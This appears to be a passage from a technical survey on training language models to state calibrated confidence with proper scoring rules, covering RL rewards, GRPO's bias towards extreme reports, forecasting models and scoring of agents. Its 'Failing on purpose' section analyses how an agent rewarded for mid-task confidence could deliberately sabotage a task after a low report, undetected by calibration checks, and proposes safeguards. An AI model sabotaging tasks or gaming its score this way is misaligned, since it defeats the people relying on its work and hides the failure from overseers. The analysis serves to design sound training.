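With the same prompt, training lowered Llama-3-8B's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Before training, nearly all of the model's confidence reports were 8 or higher, and afterwards they covered much more of the scale.

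Bani-Harouni and colleagues also compared their method with a probe, a small separate network trained on labelled examples to predict whether the model's answer is right from the model's internal activations. This method doesn't require the model to state a number.

| Model | ECE: untrained | ECE: log-score reward | ECE: probe | AUROC: untrained | AUROC: log-score reward | AUROC: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
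| Llama-3-8B | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.586 | 0.859 | 0.817 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.677 | 0.879 | 0.850 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 | 0.092 | 0.030 | 0.562 | 0.865 | 0.869 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.362 | 0.130 | 0.099 | 0.582 | 0.893 | 0.874 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.533 | 0.148 | 0.019 | 0.598 | 0.907 | 0.798 |

The probe had a lower ECE than the trained reports on all five models, though the difference on Llama-3-8B was within the margin of error. The trained reports separated right answers from wrong ones better on every model except Gemma, where the two were about level. Qwen-2.5-3B had the best AUROC of the five models but the worst ECE, so it ranked its answers very well but gave them poorly calibrated probabilities.

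The method also worked, though less well, on questions with several answers. In QAMPARI, a data set of such questions, the model lists every answer it knows and gives a confidence after each. Training on QAMPARI lowered ECE from 0.532 to 0.082 and raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.695, while accuracy stayed near 25%. (In a second comparison in the paper, a model trained and tested in the same way had an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.727.) The probe had an ECE of 0.112 and an AUROC of 0.648.

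Training on trivia carried over unevenly to other subjects. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, it cut ECE from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, ECE did not improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after). AUROC rose on both, from 0.508 to 0.665 on MedQA and from 0.543 to 0.639 on CommonsenseQA. The drop in ECE on MedQA is weak evidence of transfer, because the untrained model was highly confident but right only half the time, so almost any training that lowered its reported confidence would have cut the ECE. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that something useful transferred, though 0.665 is a modest score.

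In September 2026, Wang, Luo and colleagues reran the method on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They first trained the model with a correctness reward, then trained its confidence with the clipped log score. Average ECE over eight mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.315 to 0.169. ECE on TriviaQA, which was not in the training data this time, fell from 0.414 to 0.136. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, ECE rose from 0.030 to 0.163. The model got 95% of those problems right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.05 of that error, and the model must have become underconfident on easy problems.

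### Clipping and the eleven-point scale

The log score gives an infinite penalty for reporting a confidence of 10 in a wrong answer, and a training algorithm cannot use an infinite penalty. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore clip the reported probability to between 0.001 and 0.999, which makes the worst possible score ln 0.001 = −6.91. The main text describes this correctly, but the formula in the paper's appendix puts the limit on the wrong side for incorrect answers and would still allow ln 0. They also rescale the rewards to run from −1 to 1 and give −3 to replies in the wrong format.

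If the model could report any probability, this clipping would do little harm. For every belief between 0.001 and 0.999, the honest report would still be the only one that maximizes the expected score. Outside that range, the rule is proper but no longer strictly proper. For example, a model that is 99.99% sure would get the same score for reporting 99.99% as for reporting 99.9%. Unlike the floor in the *AlphaBet* counterexample, this clipping never gives a report of 0 a higher expected score than an honest report, because 0 always scores the same as 0.001.

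The coarse scale has a larger effect. A model that is 95% sure has to choose between 9 and 10, which are equally far from its belief.

| Report | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score at 95% | Best report for beliefs of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.292 | 75.2% to 85.5% |
| 9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.215 | 85.5% to 97.8% |
| 10, clipped to 0.999 | −0.001 | −6.908 | −0.346 | 97.8% and above |

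Reporting 9 is clearly better. Moving from 9 to 10 gains 0.104 if the answer is right and loses 4.605 if it is wrong, so the move raises the expected score only when p × 0.104 exceeds (1 − p) × 4.605, or when p is above 97.8%. By symmetry, a report of 0 is best only for beliefs below 2.2%. The cut-off for writing "certain" depends on the clipping value, which the developers added for numerical stability. Clipping at 0.01 would lower the cut-off to 96.0%, and clipping at one in a million would raise it to 99.1%.

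Rounding can account for an ECE of at most 0.078. A perfectly trained model would write 9, meaning 90%, for every belief from 85.5% to 97.8%, so the answers it marked 9 could be right at most 97.8% of the time. This gap of 0.078 is the widest that any report on the scale allows. The ECEs for Gemma (0.092) and the two Qwen models (0.130 and 0.148) are higher, so rounding alone cannot explain them, and training on these models fell short of the optimum that the theorem describes.

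### Why reports stay bunched together

One likely reason is that RL can reward only the reports that a model tries. Wang and colleagues found that before any confidence training, fewer than 5% of three models' confidence reports were below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong.

Wang and colleagues show that, under the Brier score, the push towards a particular report is the model's current probability of giving that report multiplied by the report's advantage over the model's average report. The algebra is the same for the log score. Suppose that answers of a certain kind are right 60% of the time, and that the model writes 95% under 99 of every 100 such answers and 60% under the other one. Under the log score, the honest report beats the average by 0.55, but the push towards it is only 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.0055. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.139,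 about 25 times as strong. By the theorem, 60% is the best report, but a model that almost never writes 60% moves towards it very slowly.

To address this, they fine-tuned the model before RL on examples spread evenly over a hundred confidence values. Each example's target was the average of the model's success rate over 50 attempts at that question and the result of the particular attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With this fine-tuning, log-score training reached an average ECE of 0.143 in mathematics, compared with 0.169 without it, and AUROC rose from 0.811 to 0.870. The model remained underconfident on GSM8K (0.177).

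### ConfTuner: the same idea without sampling

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, also score the confidence given to an answer the model has already produced, but they use supervised training and a Brier-type loss. When the model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability to each of the tokens from 0 to 100. RL draws one of these tokens and scores it. ConfTuner works out the Brier penalty for all 101 and averages them, using the model's own probabilities as weights:

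loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

Here qᵢ is the probability that the model writes i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. RL with a Brier reward would need many samples to estimate this average. This loss also updates unlikely tokens without their having to be sampled, although the update towards each one still shrinks with its probability.

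The proof that this loss is proper has two steps. First, for answers that are right with probability p, the expected loss is a weighted average of the expected penalties of the individual tokens, so it is lowest when the model puts all its weight on the token with the lowest expected penalty. Second, the expected Brier penalty grows with the squared distance between the report and p, so that token is the one nearest to p. The Brier score therefore has a simpler rounding rule than the log score. On an eleven-point scale, the cut-off between 9 and 10 would be at 95%, halfway between them.

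Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, most of which require combining several facts. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE on new HotpotQA questions fell from 0.480 to 0.041. Over five data sets, four of them unlike the training data, its average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 and its average AUROC rose from 0.592 to 0.674. Qwen-2.5-7B improved much less. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.631 to 0.421, and it got only 29% of those questions right, so it was still badly overconfident. Llama's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 66.8% on a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions and from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA. The loss did not reward worse answers, so the drop is probably a side effect of using the same network for answers and confidence reports.

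Training with ConfTuner took four minutes on four graphics processors, whereas each Rewarding Doubt run took seven days on one processor of the same type. The two papers used different training data and different judges, so we can't tell from their calibration figures which score is better. When Li and colleagues compared confidence scales directly, training Llama with confidences from 0 to 9 gave an ECE of 0.061, and training with 0 to 100 gave 0.041.

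A finer scale helps only if the model uses it. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that a user could apply between 10 and 22 distinct cut-offs to the reports of models trained with RL to write calibrated numbers. On programming problems, one model gave its highest value to half of its answers, so a user who wanted only the most reliable fifth could not pick them out. Fan and colleagues propose reserving two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and using the share of probability on the first as the confidence. That number varies continuously, and training can adjust it directly through a squared-error loss. This method gave 372 usable cut-offs in mathematics and 932 in programming. However, the user has to read the number from the model's token probabilities because the model no longer writes it out.

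### Whether training uncovers a belief

An ECE of 0.023 means that, on questions like those in training, the trained model's reports match how often its answers pass the judge. Training might have taught the model to report an estimate of its own reliability that it already had, or might have built a new estimate by linking features of questions and answers to past success. Only the first explanation would justify saying that the log score made the model reveal what it believed.

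Some evidence favours the first account. Bani-Harouni and colleagues take the probe's success as a sign that the model's internal state already contains information about whether an answer is true, which the untrained model fails to use. Li and colleagues also fitted a simple linear classifier to the internal state of a Llama model that had not been retrained. Its average AUROC was 0.656, close to the 0.674 from retraining the model and well above the 0.592 from simply asking it. So most of the useful information was in the model's internal state before any confidence training.

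However, a model can predict success using information other than beliefs about itself. Questions about obscure people are hard for almost every model, and any model that recognises an obscure question can predict that others will fail on it. Li and colleagues trained their small Llama model to rate answers written by GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. Llama could not see GPT-4o's internal state, so its ratings were not reports of GPT-4o's private belief. They were still better than GPT-4o's own ratings, with an average ECE of 0.097 against 0.164 and an AUROC of 0.628 against 0.595. In *Generalized Correctness Models (2025)*, two models of about 70 billion parameters learned to predict their own and each other's correctness on exam questions. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama3-70B did.

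How well calibration transfers also depends on the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on grade-school mathematics instead of HotpotQA, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231 rather than 0.041. If training had only taught the model to report an estimate it already had, the choice of training questions should have mattered less. The failure to improve calibration on CommonsenseQA is further evidence against this explanation. Neither result is decisive, because a model could have good estimates in one subject and poor ones in another.

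Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested for private knowledge more directly by training probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probes used either that model's internal state or that of a different model given the same question. Across the full test sets, a model's own state offered no clear advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, which could hide an advantage. When only one model was right, the model's own state predicted correctness about 5% better on factual questions, but no better on mathematical ones. The probes used internal states from the question alone, so they would miss any information about reliability that emerges while the model writes its answer. The factual sets included TriviaQA, so a trained report of 7 on a trivia question may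 draw slightly on information available only from that model's state, but most of it could be predicted from another model's state after reading the question.

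## Training algorithms that rescale the score

A training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the model. If it transforms them first, the honest report may no longer be the best one, even when the answer is frozen and the scoring rule is proper. The same thing happens with a forecaster who isn't risk-neutral.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, does transform the score. It dates from 2024, when researchers used it to train a model on mathematics problems, and it repeats four steps:

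1. The model writes several outputs for the same question.
2. The grader gives each output a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. The resulting number is the output's advantage.
4. The algorithm makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

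### How exaggeration comes to pay

Suppose an event has probability 0.7 and the model samples two reports, 0.6 and 0.9. Both face the same outcome.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score of 0.6 | −0.511 | −0.916 | −0.632 |
| Log score of 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |
| Advantage of 0.9, mean subtracted | +0.203 | −0.693 | −0.066 |
| Advantage of 0.9, mean subtracted and divided | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

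A report of 0.6 has a higher expected raw log score than a report of 0.9. The 0.9 report scores 0.405 more when the event happens and 1.386 less when it doesn't, and the larger loss outweighs the more frequent gain. With two reports, the standard deviation is always half the gap between their scores, so the division turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1. The result then depends only on which report was closer to the outcome, and 0.9 does better on average because it is closer seven times in ten. A report of 0.99 would beat 0.9 in the same way. Switching to the Brier score would not change this, because it also gives the closer report the higher score.

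Subtracting the mean does no harm by itself. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that, with G outputs in a group, the subtraction multiplies every expected advantage by (G − 1)/G. With eight outputs, each expected advantage keeps its sign and shrinks to seven-eighths of its size.

In larger groups, the sizes of wins and losses still have some influence. *AlphaBet* proves that as the group grows, the divided scores push the model towards a tilted probability instead of the true one. For two outcomes, and ignoring a small constant that engineers add to the divisor, the formula amounts to

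tilted odds = true odds × σ₀/σ₁

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the scores the model's reports would earn if the event happened, and σ₀ is the same quantity if it didn't.

Suppose the model already reports close to 0.7, with slight variation. A small change in the report then changes the log score at a rate of 1/0.7 if the event happens and 1/0.3 if it doesn't, so σ₀/σ₁ is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The true odds are also 2.33, and multiplying the two gives tilted odds of 5.44, a probability of 0.845. Once the reports reach 0.845, the same calculation gives a target of 0.927. The target always has 2.33 times the odds of the current reports, so the reports keep rising until they reach 1. For events less likely than not, the reports fall towards 0 in the same way.

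Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias when they simulated the Brier score, and they suspected that it affects strictly proper rules in general. It does affect them when reports are tightly clustered, at least if the rule is smooth. If honesty is optimal at a report r, a small change to r must gain nothing on average, so the score's slopes for the two outcomes must have the same ratio that produced the drift above.

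When reports are spread evenly over the whole scale, σ₀ and σ₁ are equal and the target is correct. Training can therefore appear to work at first and become biased as the reports converge. The division is less of a problem for mathematics answers, because each question has a fixed right answer and so the divisor cannot depend on a chance outcome. But it is a problem again if the model has to state its confidence, because answers that it cannot tell apart are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

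### Testing the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial data with known probabilities. They sorted 10,000 questions into 20 categories and gave each category its own rate of "yes" answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Their model was only a table of adjustable numbers that chose a report from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. The reward was the log score.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of real biological experiments. The experimenters had used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down one gene at a time and measure the effect on the cell. The model received the name of the gene and a description of a cell trait, and gave a probability between 1% and 99% that the effect was strong. The test set contained only genes absent from training.

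Both experiments compared GRPO with a version that skips the division and with two other algorithms that never divide, RLOO and PPO. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other outputs in the group, and PPO subtracts the reward predicted by a second, learned model.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | AUROC, artificial data | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
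| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial data, GRPO drove the reports to 0.99 for every category with a probability above 50% and to 0.01 for every category below. Its AUROC fell because a category at 55% and one at 95% received the same report. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem, because accuracy depends only on whether a report is above or below 50%. Accuracy was about 75% for all four algorithms on the artificial data and 67% or 68% on the gene experiments.

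A careful developer would suffer somewhat less damage than the gene experiment shows. GRPO's average reward on held-out questions began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where the reports would end up. Stopping early would have limited the damage but not removed the bias.

### Forecasters trained on real events

The same problem arose in training models to forecast world events. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with news headlines from before each forecast date. The reward was the Brier score. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without the division. Some events are nearly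 certain and warrant extreme forecasts, but the model also gave a probability of 1 to events it had treated as somewhat uncertain in its reasoning.

Dropping the division made some outputs mix English with Chinese or turn into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues penalized such text and added 100,000 machine-generated training questions. The resulting model had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model and 0.043 for the market's prices.

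*AlphaBet* reports a cleaner test, with a larger model (GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion parameters) that searches dated news articles before it forecasts. One pair of runs used the Brier score as the reward, and another pair used the log score. Within each pair, the runs differed only in the division. The table gives the average Brier score on events after the training period. The score for each event is summed over its possible outcomes, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst.

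| Reward | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Training with the division gave a worse score than the untrained model's 0.731. Some of the gap in the first row comes from unusable forecasts, which count as the worst possible: the run with the division produced 121 out of 3,188, and the run without it only 3. In the second row, the counts were 10 and 13, so unusable forecasts cannot explain that gap. How often the model's favoured outcome occurred did not differ significantly in either pair. With more than two outcomes, the tilt can also flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes, but in these runs it made the forecasts too extreme.

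### Rare, very large penalties

Dividing by the standard deviation is meant to keep any single question from dominating an update. This is needed more with the log score than with the Brier score.

Suppose one question in a batch is about a near-certain event, with sampled reports of 0.95 and 0.99, and another is about a toss-up, with reports of 0.45 and 0.55. If the near-certain event fails to happen, the log scores of its two reports differ by 1.609. The log scores of the toss-up's reports differ by 0.201 whatever the outcome, so the near-certain question carries eight times the weight. Under the Brier score, the gaps are 0.078 for the near-certain question and 0.100 for the toss-up, so the near-certain question carries slightly less weight.

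A model learns not to report 99% too often by being penalized when events it gave 99% don't happen. These misses are rare, and whether a batch contains one is largely luck, so log-score updates can vary a great deal from one batch to the next. Sampling more reports per question doesn't remove this noise, because all the reports are scored against the same outcome. To reduce it, developers can average over more questions, adjust the model in smaller steps, or limit the size of the penalty.

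Many training projects use the Brier score. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues noted that its limited range caps the variance of the rewards, which makes it safer to drop GRPO's division by their standard deviation. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which uses GRPO to train an agent that searches before forecasting, chose the Brier score partly because a bounded reward gives less noisy updates. *FutureWorld* (2026) also uses the Brier score with GRPO, on questions about events that are still unfolding.

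It is less clear that the log score trains worse models. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 7,076 news questions under five strictly proper rules, always without the division. They clipped reported probabilities to the same range as Bani-Harouni and colleagues. They repeated the log and Brier runs three times each and tested the models on 965 new questions:

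| Average of three runs | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the log score | 0.043 | 0.1651 | −0.513 | 0.740 |
| Trained on the Brier score | 0.066 | 0.1662 | −0.524 | 0.740 |

The log-trained models did slightly better even on the Brier score. However, individual runs varied, and the highest ECE among the log-trained models (0.063) was above the lowest among the Brier-trained ones (0.059). In the undivided *AlphaBet* runs, by contrast, the Brier-trained model did better on both scores. These experiments give no strong reason to avoid the log score once its worst penalty is capped.

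The choice of rule can still matter. One of the other rules in the five-way comparison concentrates its rewards on reports near 0.5 and barely distinguishes among reports near 0 or among reports near 1. In a single run, the model trained with this rule had an ECE of 0.095, not much better than the untrained model's 0.110. The rule has the same best report as the log score, but limited training with it did not bring the model as close to that report.

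Turtel and colleagues also dropped the penalty, common in RL, for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, training maximises a mixture of the proper score and closeness to the original model's reports. A small penalty may be harmless, since Bereket and Leskovec kept one and still obtained well-calibrated models.

Replacing the outcome with a less random training target also reduces noise. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes rewarding a model for predicting Polymarket's prices. This made it easier to keep training stable, but the writer later switched to real outcomes because prices had their own limits and biases. A model trained on prices learns to report the market's probability, including any errors in it.

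### Minimising the loss directly

RL adds its own noise by sampling reports. When the outcome is already on record and the model gives its probabilities as numbers, developers can calculate the best adjustment without sampling. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a small model that routes documents, such as court communications, to the right office. The model reads the document and a list of options, then gives a probability for each option without writing text.

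They compare this with an RL scheme that samples one option and pays 1 minus its probability if the option is right, or 0 minus its probability if it is wrong. Write pₐ for the probability of option a, and let cₐ be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. In RL, each sampled option contributes its reward times the slope of ln pₐ, so the average update is

Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ) × slope of ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ) × slope of pₐ = −½ × slope of Σ (pₐ − cₐ)²

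The first step holds because the slope of ln pₐ is the slope of pₐ divided by pₐ. The last expression is half the update from minimising the Brier score directly.

Suppose there are two options and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.7. Training adjusts the model's log-odds, the logarithm of 0.7/0.3. The sampled update is 0.09 when the model draws the right option and 0.21 when it draws the wrong one, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.126. The direct calculation gives 0.126 every time.

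Direct training also limits the effect of the log score's unbounded penalty. If the model gives probability q to what happened, the slope of ln q with respect to the log-odds is 1 − q, which never exceeds 1. At q = 0.001, the score is −6.9 but the slope is 0.999. RL uses the size of the score, whereas direct training uses only the slope, which is one reason pretraining can use log loss without clipping it. The Brier score's slope at q = 0.001 is only about 0.002, so training directly on it gives a confidently wrong model almost no correction. Antunes and colleagues train on the sum of the two losses, intending log loss to correct confident mistakes and the bounded Brier term to keep a few mislabelled examples from dominating.

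Direct training isn't always possible. A forecaster that searches the news and reasons in text makes a series of discrete choices before it writes a number, and the score has no gradient with respect to a choice between two search queries. In other cases, developers see only the result of the action taken. Antunes and colleagues point out that sending a document to one office reveals whether that office was right, but if it was wrong, doesn't reveal which office was right.

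An experiment in *AlphaBet* suggests how much forecasting skill depends on such choices. When the trained and untrained models forecast from the same fixed sets of articles, without searching, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 lower. Using articles found by the trained model rather than the untrained one lowered the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. Developers could directly score the last part of that step, where the model states its probability, by averaging the penalty over every number the model might write, as ConfTuner does. They could keep sampling for the search and the reasoning.

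## Repeated reports and contests for the best score

A model that answers a question and states its confidence is then finished, so it cannot act to make its report come true. An agent is a model that works through a long task step by step, using tools such as a web browser. If it reports its chance of success along the way, what it does after each report affects how well that report scores.

### Failing on purpose

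Suppose an agent reports a 0.3 chance of success midway through a task. Under the log score, it will receive −0.357 if the task fails and −1.204 if it succeeds, so from then on failure scores 0.847 higher than success. In general, after a report of r, the score for success minus the score for failure is ln(r/(1 − r)), which is negative when r is below 0.5.

A later report doesn't cancel this. Suppose the agent then finds a fix that would raise its chance of success to 0.9, and its final score is the average of the scores for its two reports. If it applies the fix and reports 0.9, its expected score is −0.722. If it deliberately ruins the task and reports 0, its score is −0.178. The second report is honest in both cases.

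The same problem arises with human forecasters. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a company's internal prediction market on whether a product will launch successfully may encourage sabotage. They characterise the proper scoring rules that avoid this. When the only outcomes are success and failure, success must score at least as high as failure, whatever the forecaster reports. Developers can meet this condition by adding a fixed bonus for success. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so honesty still maximises the expected score.

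Under the Brier score, failure scores 1 − 2r more than success. This difference is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is always enough. No bonus is enough for the log score, because the advantage of failing grows without limit as the report approaches 0. If developers clip reports at 0.001, a bonus of 6.91 is enough. These figures assume that developers average the scores of several reports. If they add the scores instead, the bonus has to grow with the number of reports.

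An agent that plans ahead can fail on purpose without making a false report. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studies workers who predict their own behaviour. In one example, a worker forecasts how likely she is to take a photograph in the daytime rather than at night, and a proper score rewards her forecast. She prefers daytime if it is sunny and night if it rains, which has a probability of 10%, and she has no preference if it is cloudy. When the maximum reward is 5, her best plan is to forecast a 90% chance of daytime and work at night only if it rains. When the maximum is 10, her best plan is to forecast 100% and work in the daytime whatever the weather.

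Oka and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper score, the worker's best forecast matches what she will then choose to do. An agent that cares only about its score could therefore report a 0 probability of success and then fail deliberately, earning a perfect score. It would also be perfectly calibrated, so calibration statistics would not reveal the sabotage. This is the mid-task version of picking a surely wrong answer before stating a confidence. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from influencing the outcome through the people who read a forecast. A later section discusses this distinction.

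RL could produce this behaviour even in an agent that doesn't plan. If the training program credits the log score to every action in a run, a run that fails after a low report will score better than one that succeeds after the same report. The algorithm then makes the actions that led to failure more likely. Developers can avoid this by training the actions on task success alone and applying the log score only to the tokens of the report, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did with frozen answers. The problem could remain if the agent can read its earlier reports, because writing "0" might make it give up sooner, and training would then favour writing "0". Hiding past reports from the agent would prevent this.

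### Scoring every step

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a way to evaluate a whole series of reports, which they call the Trajectory Proper Score. If the agent reports F₁, F₂, …, F_T over T steps, and Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, the score is

TPS = Σ wₜ S(Fₜ, Y)

S can be any strictly proper score for two outcomes, such as the log score. The evaluator fixes the weights wₜ in advance. They must be positive, and by default they decline steadily, so a four-step task has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose an agent reports 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 and then succeeds. With the log score, its total is

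0.4 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.9 = −0.745.

The right report at each step is qₜ, the probability of eventual success given everything that has happened so far. It rises when the work goes well and falls when it goes badly. An evaluator could estimate it by restarting the same agent many times from that point and counting the successes. The proof applies the ordinary theorem separately at each step, even though all the reports concern the same outcome. Given the history, no report has a higher expected score than qₜ. The expected losses from misreporting are never negative, so their weighted sum is zero only if every report is right.

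Some evaluators instead combine an agent's reports into one number and score that, which can give the agent a reason to misreport. Suppose an agent's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the evaluator applies the Brier score to the average of its two reports. Honest reports average 0.6. After reporting 0.5, the agent would expect a better score if it reported 0.9, because that brings the average to 0.7, its current belief.

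The proof for the Trajectory Proper Score assumes that the agent's behaviour stays fixed, so that different reports are compared on the same runs with the same chances of success. That holds when an evaluator scores recorded runs, as Raghu and colleagues intended. It doesn't hold if developers use the score as a training reward, because training changes how the agent acts. The incentive to fail after a low report then returns. The assumption can also be false without training. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* describes a system that feeds an agent's stated confidence back to it as a control signal. Different reports would lead that agent to act differently, so there is no single series of success probabilities to compare them against.

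Raghu and colleagues tested the score on runs by Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. On 201 customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench, the model's stated confidence was nearly always close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. They fitted a curve to convert these numbers into better-calibrated probabilities. The conversion lowered AUROC by only 0.010 but raised the logarithmic version of the Trajectory Proper Score by 5.67. Before conversion, the reports scored 5.66 worse than stating the overall success rate every time. After conversion, the reports scored only 0.008 better than that baseline, so they contained almost no useful information about which tasks would succeed.

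The size of the improvement is not very informative by itself, because it depends on where the evaluator clips reports. A report of 0.95 on a failed task scores −3.00, so an average this low must come largely from reports of 1.00 on failed tasks. Without clipping, each of those reports would score minus infinity.

Unfinished runs cause another problem. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, 163 usable runs finished and 145 reached the step limit. Scoring only the finished runs gave an average of −0.816. Counting the others as failures raised the average to −0.657, because the converted confidence was fairly low and low reports score well on failures. Raghu and colleagues point out that this version elicits the probability that the agent succeeds before the limit, not that it would eventually succeed. They also give an exact version that weights the two possible outcomes of an unfinished run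 by their probabilities, but the evaluator has to estimate these, for example by letting the agent continue. Neither version suits runs that a monitor stopped because they looked likely to fail.

If the simpler version were used as a training reward, an agent that had given low reports could very easily fail on purpose by letting the time run out. Raghu and colleagues did not train any agents on the score, so their results don't show whether an agent would learn to do this.

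### When only the best score wins

A prize for the best score can also give models an incentive to misreport. Suppose two models both believe an event has probability 0.7, and only the one with the higher score wins. If one reports 0.70 and the other 0.71, the second wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. If it had also reported 0.70, the two would have tied and each would have had a 50% chance of winning. The exaggeration lowers its expected log score by only 0.00024 but raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The other model can respond with 0.72, and the escalation stops only when both report 1.

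With more entrants, the best forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice can win only by reporting a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1.

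Andrew Landgraf exploited this when he won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He modelled each team's chances and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize, as quoted in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021).

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. If there is one event and the rivals' reports are fixed, an entrant's report can lead to only four results: the entrant wins whatever happens, wins only if the event happens, wins only if it doesn't, or never wins. Since there are infinitely many possible reports, many lead to the same result, and the entrant has no reason to prefer the honest report to others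 with the same result.

Their remedy is to award the prize by lottery. Each entrant's score must lie between 0 and 1, and with n entrants, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

An entrant cannot change the other entrants' scores, so it maximises its chance of winning by maximising its own expected score, which means reporting honestly. Its attitude to risk doesn't matter, because it can only win or lose. If the score is 1 minus the Brier score, and one of the two models that believe the probability is 0.7 exaggerates to 0.9, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 48%.

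The lottery cannot use the log score directly as a chance of winning, because the score has no lower limit and a probability cannot be negative. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no strictly truthful contest can always give the entrant with the higher expected log score a better chance of winning. Clipping reports at 0.001 and rescaling the score to run from 0 to 1 would make the lottery possible. Honesty would still be optimal, but for beliefs beyond the clipping limits, other reports would do equally well. An entrant who believed 0.7 but reported 0.9 would lower their chance of winning by only about 1 percentage point.

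The lottery is poor at finding the best forecaster. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants would win at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore also propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate entrant becomes almost certain to win the prize. Honest reporting remains optimal if entrants regard the questions as independent.

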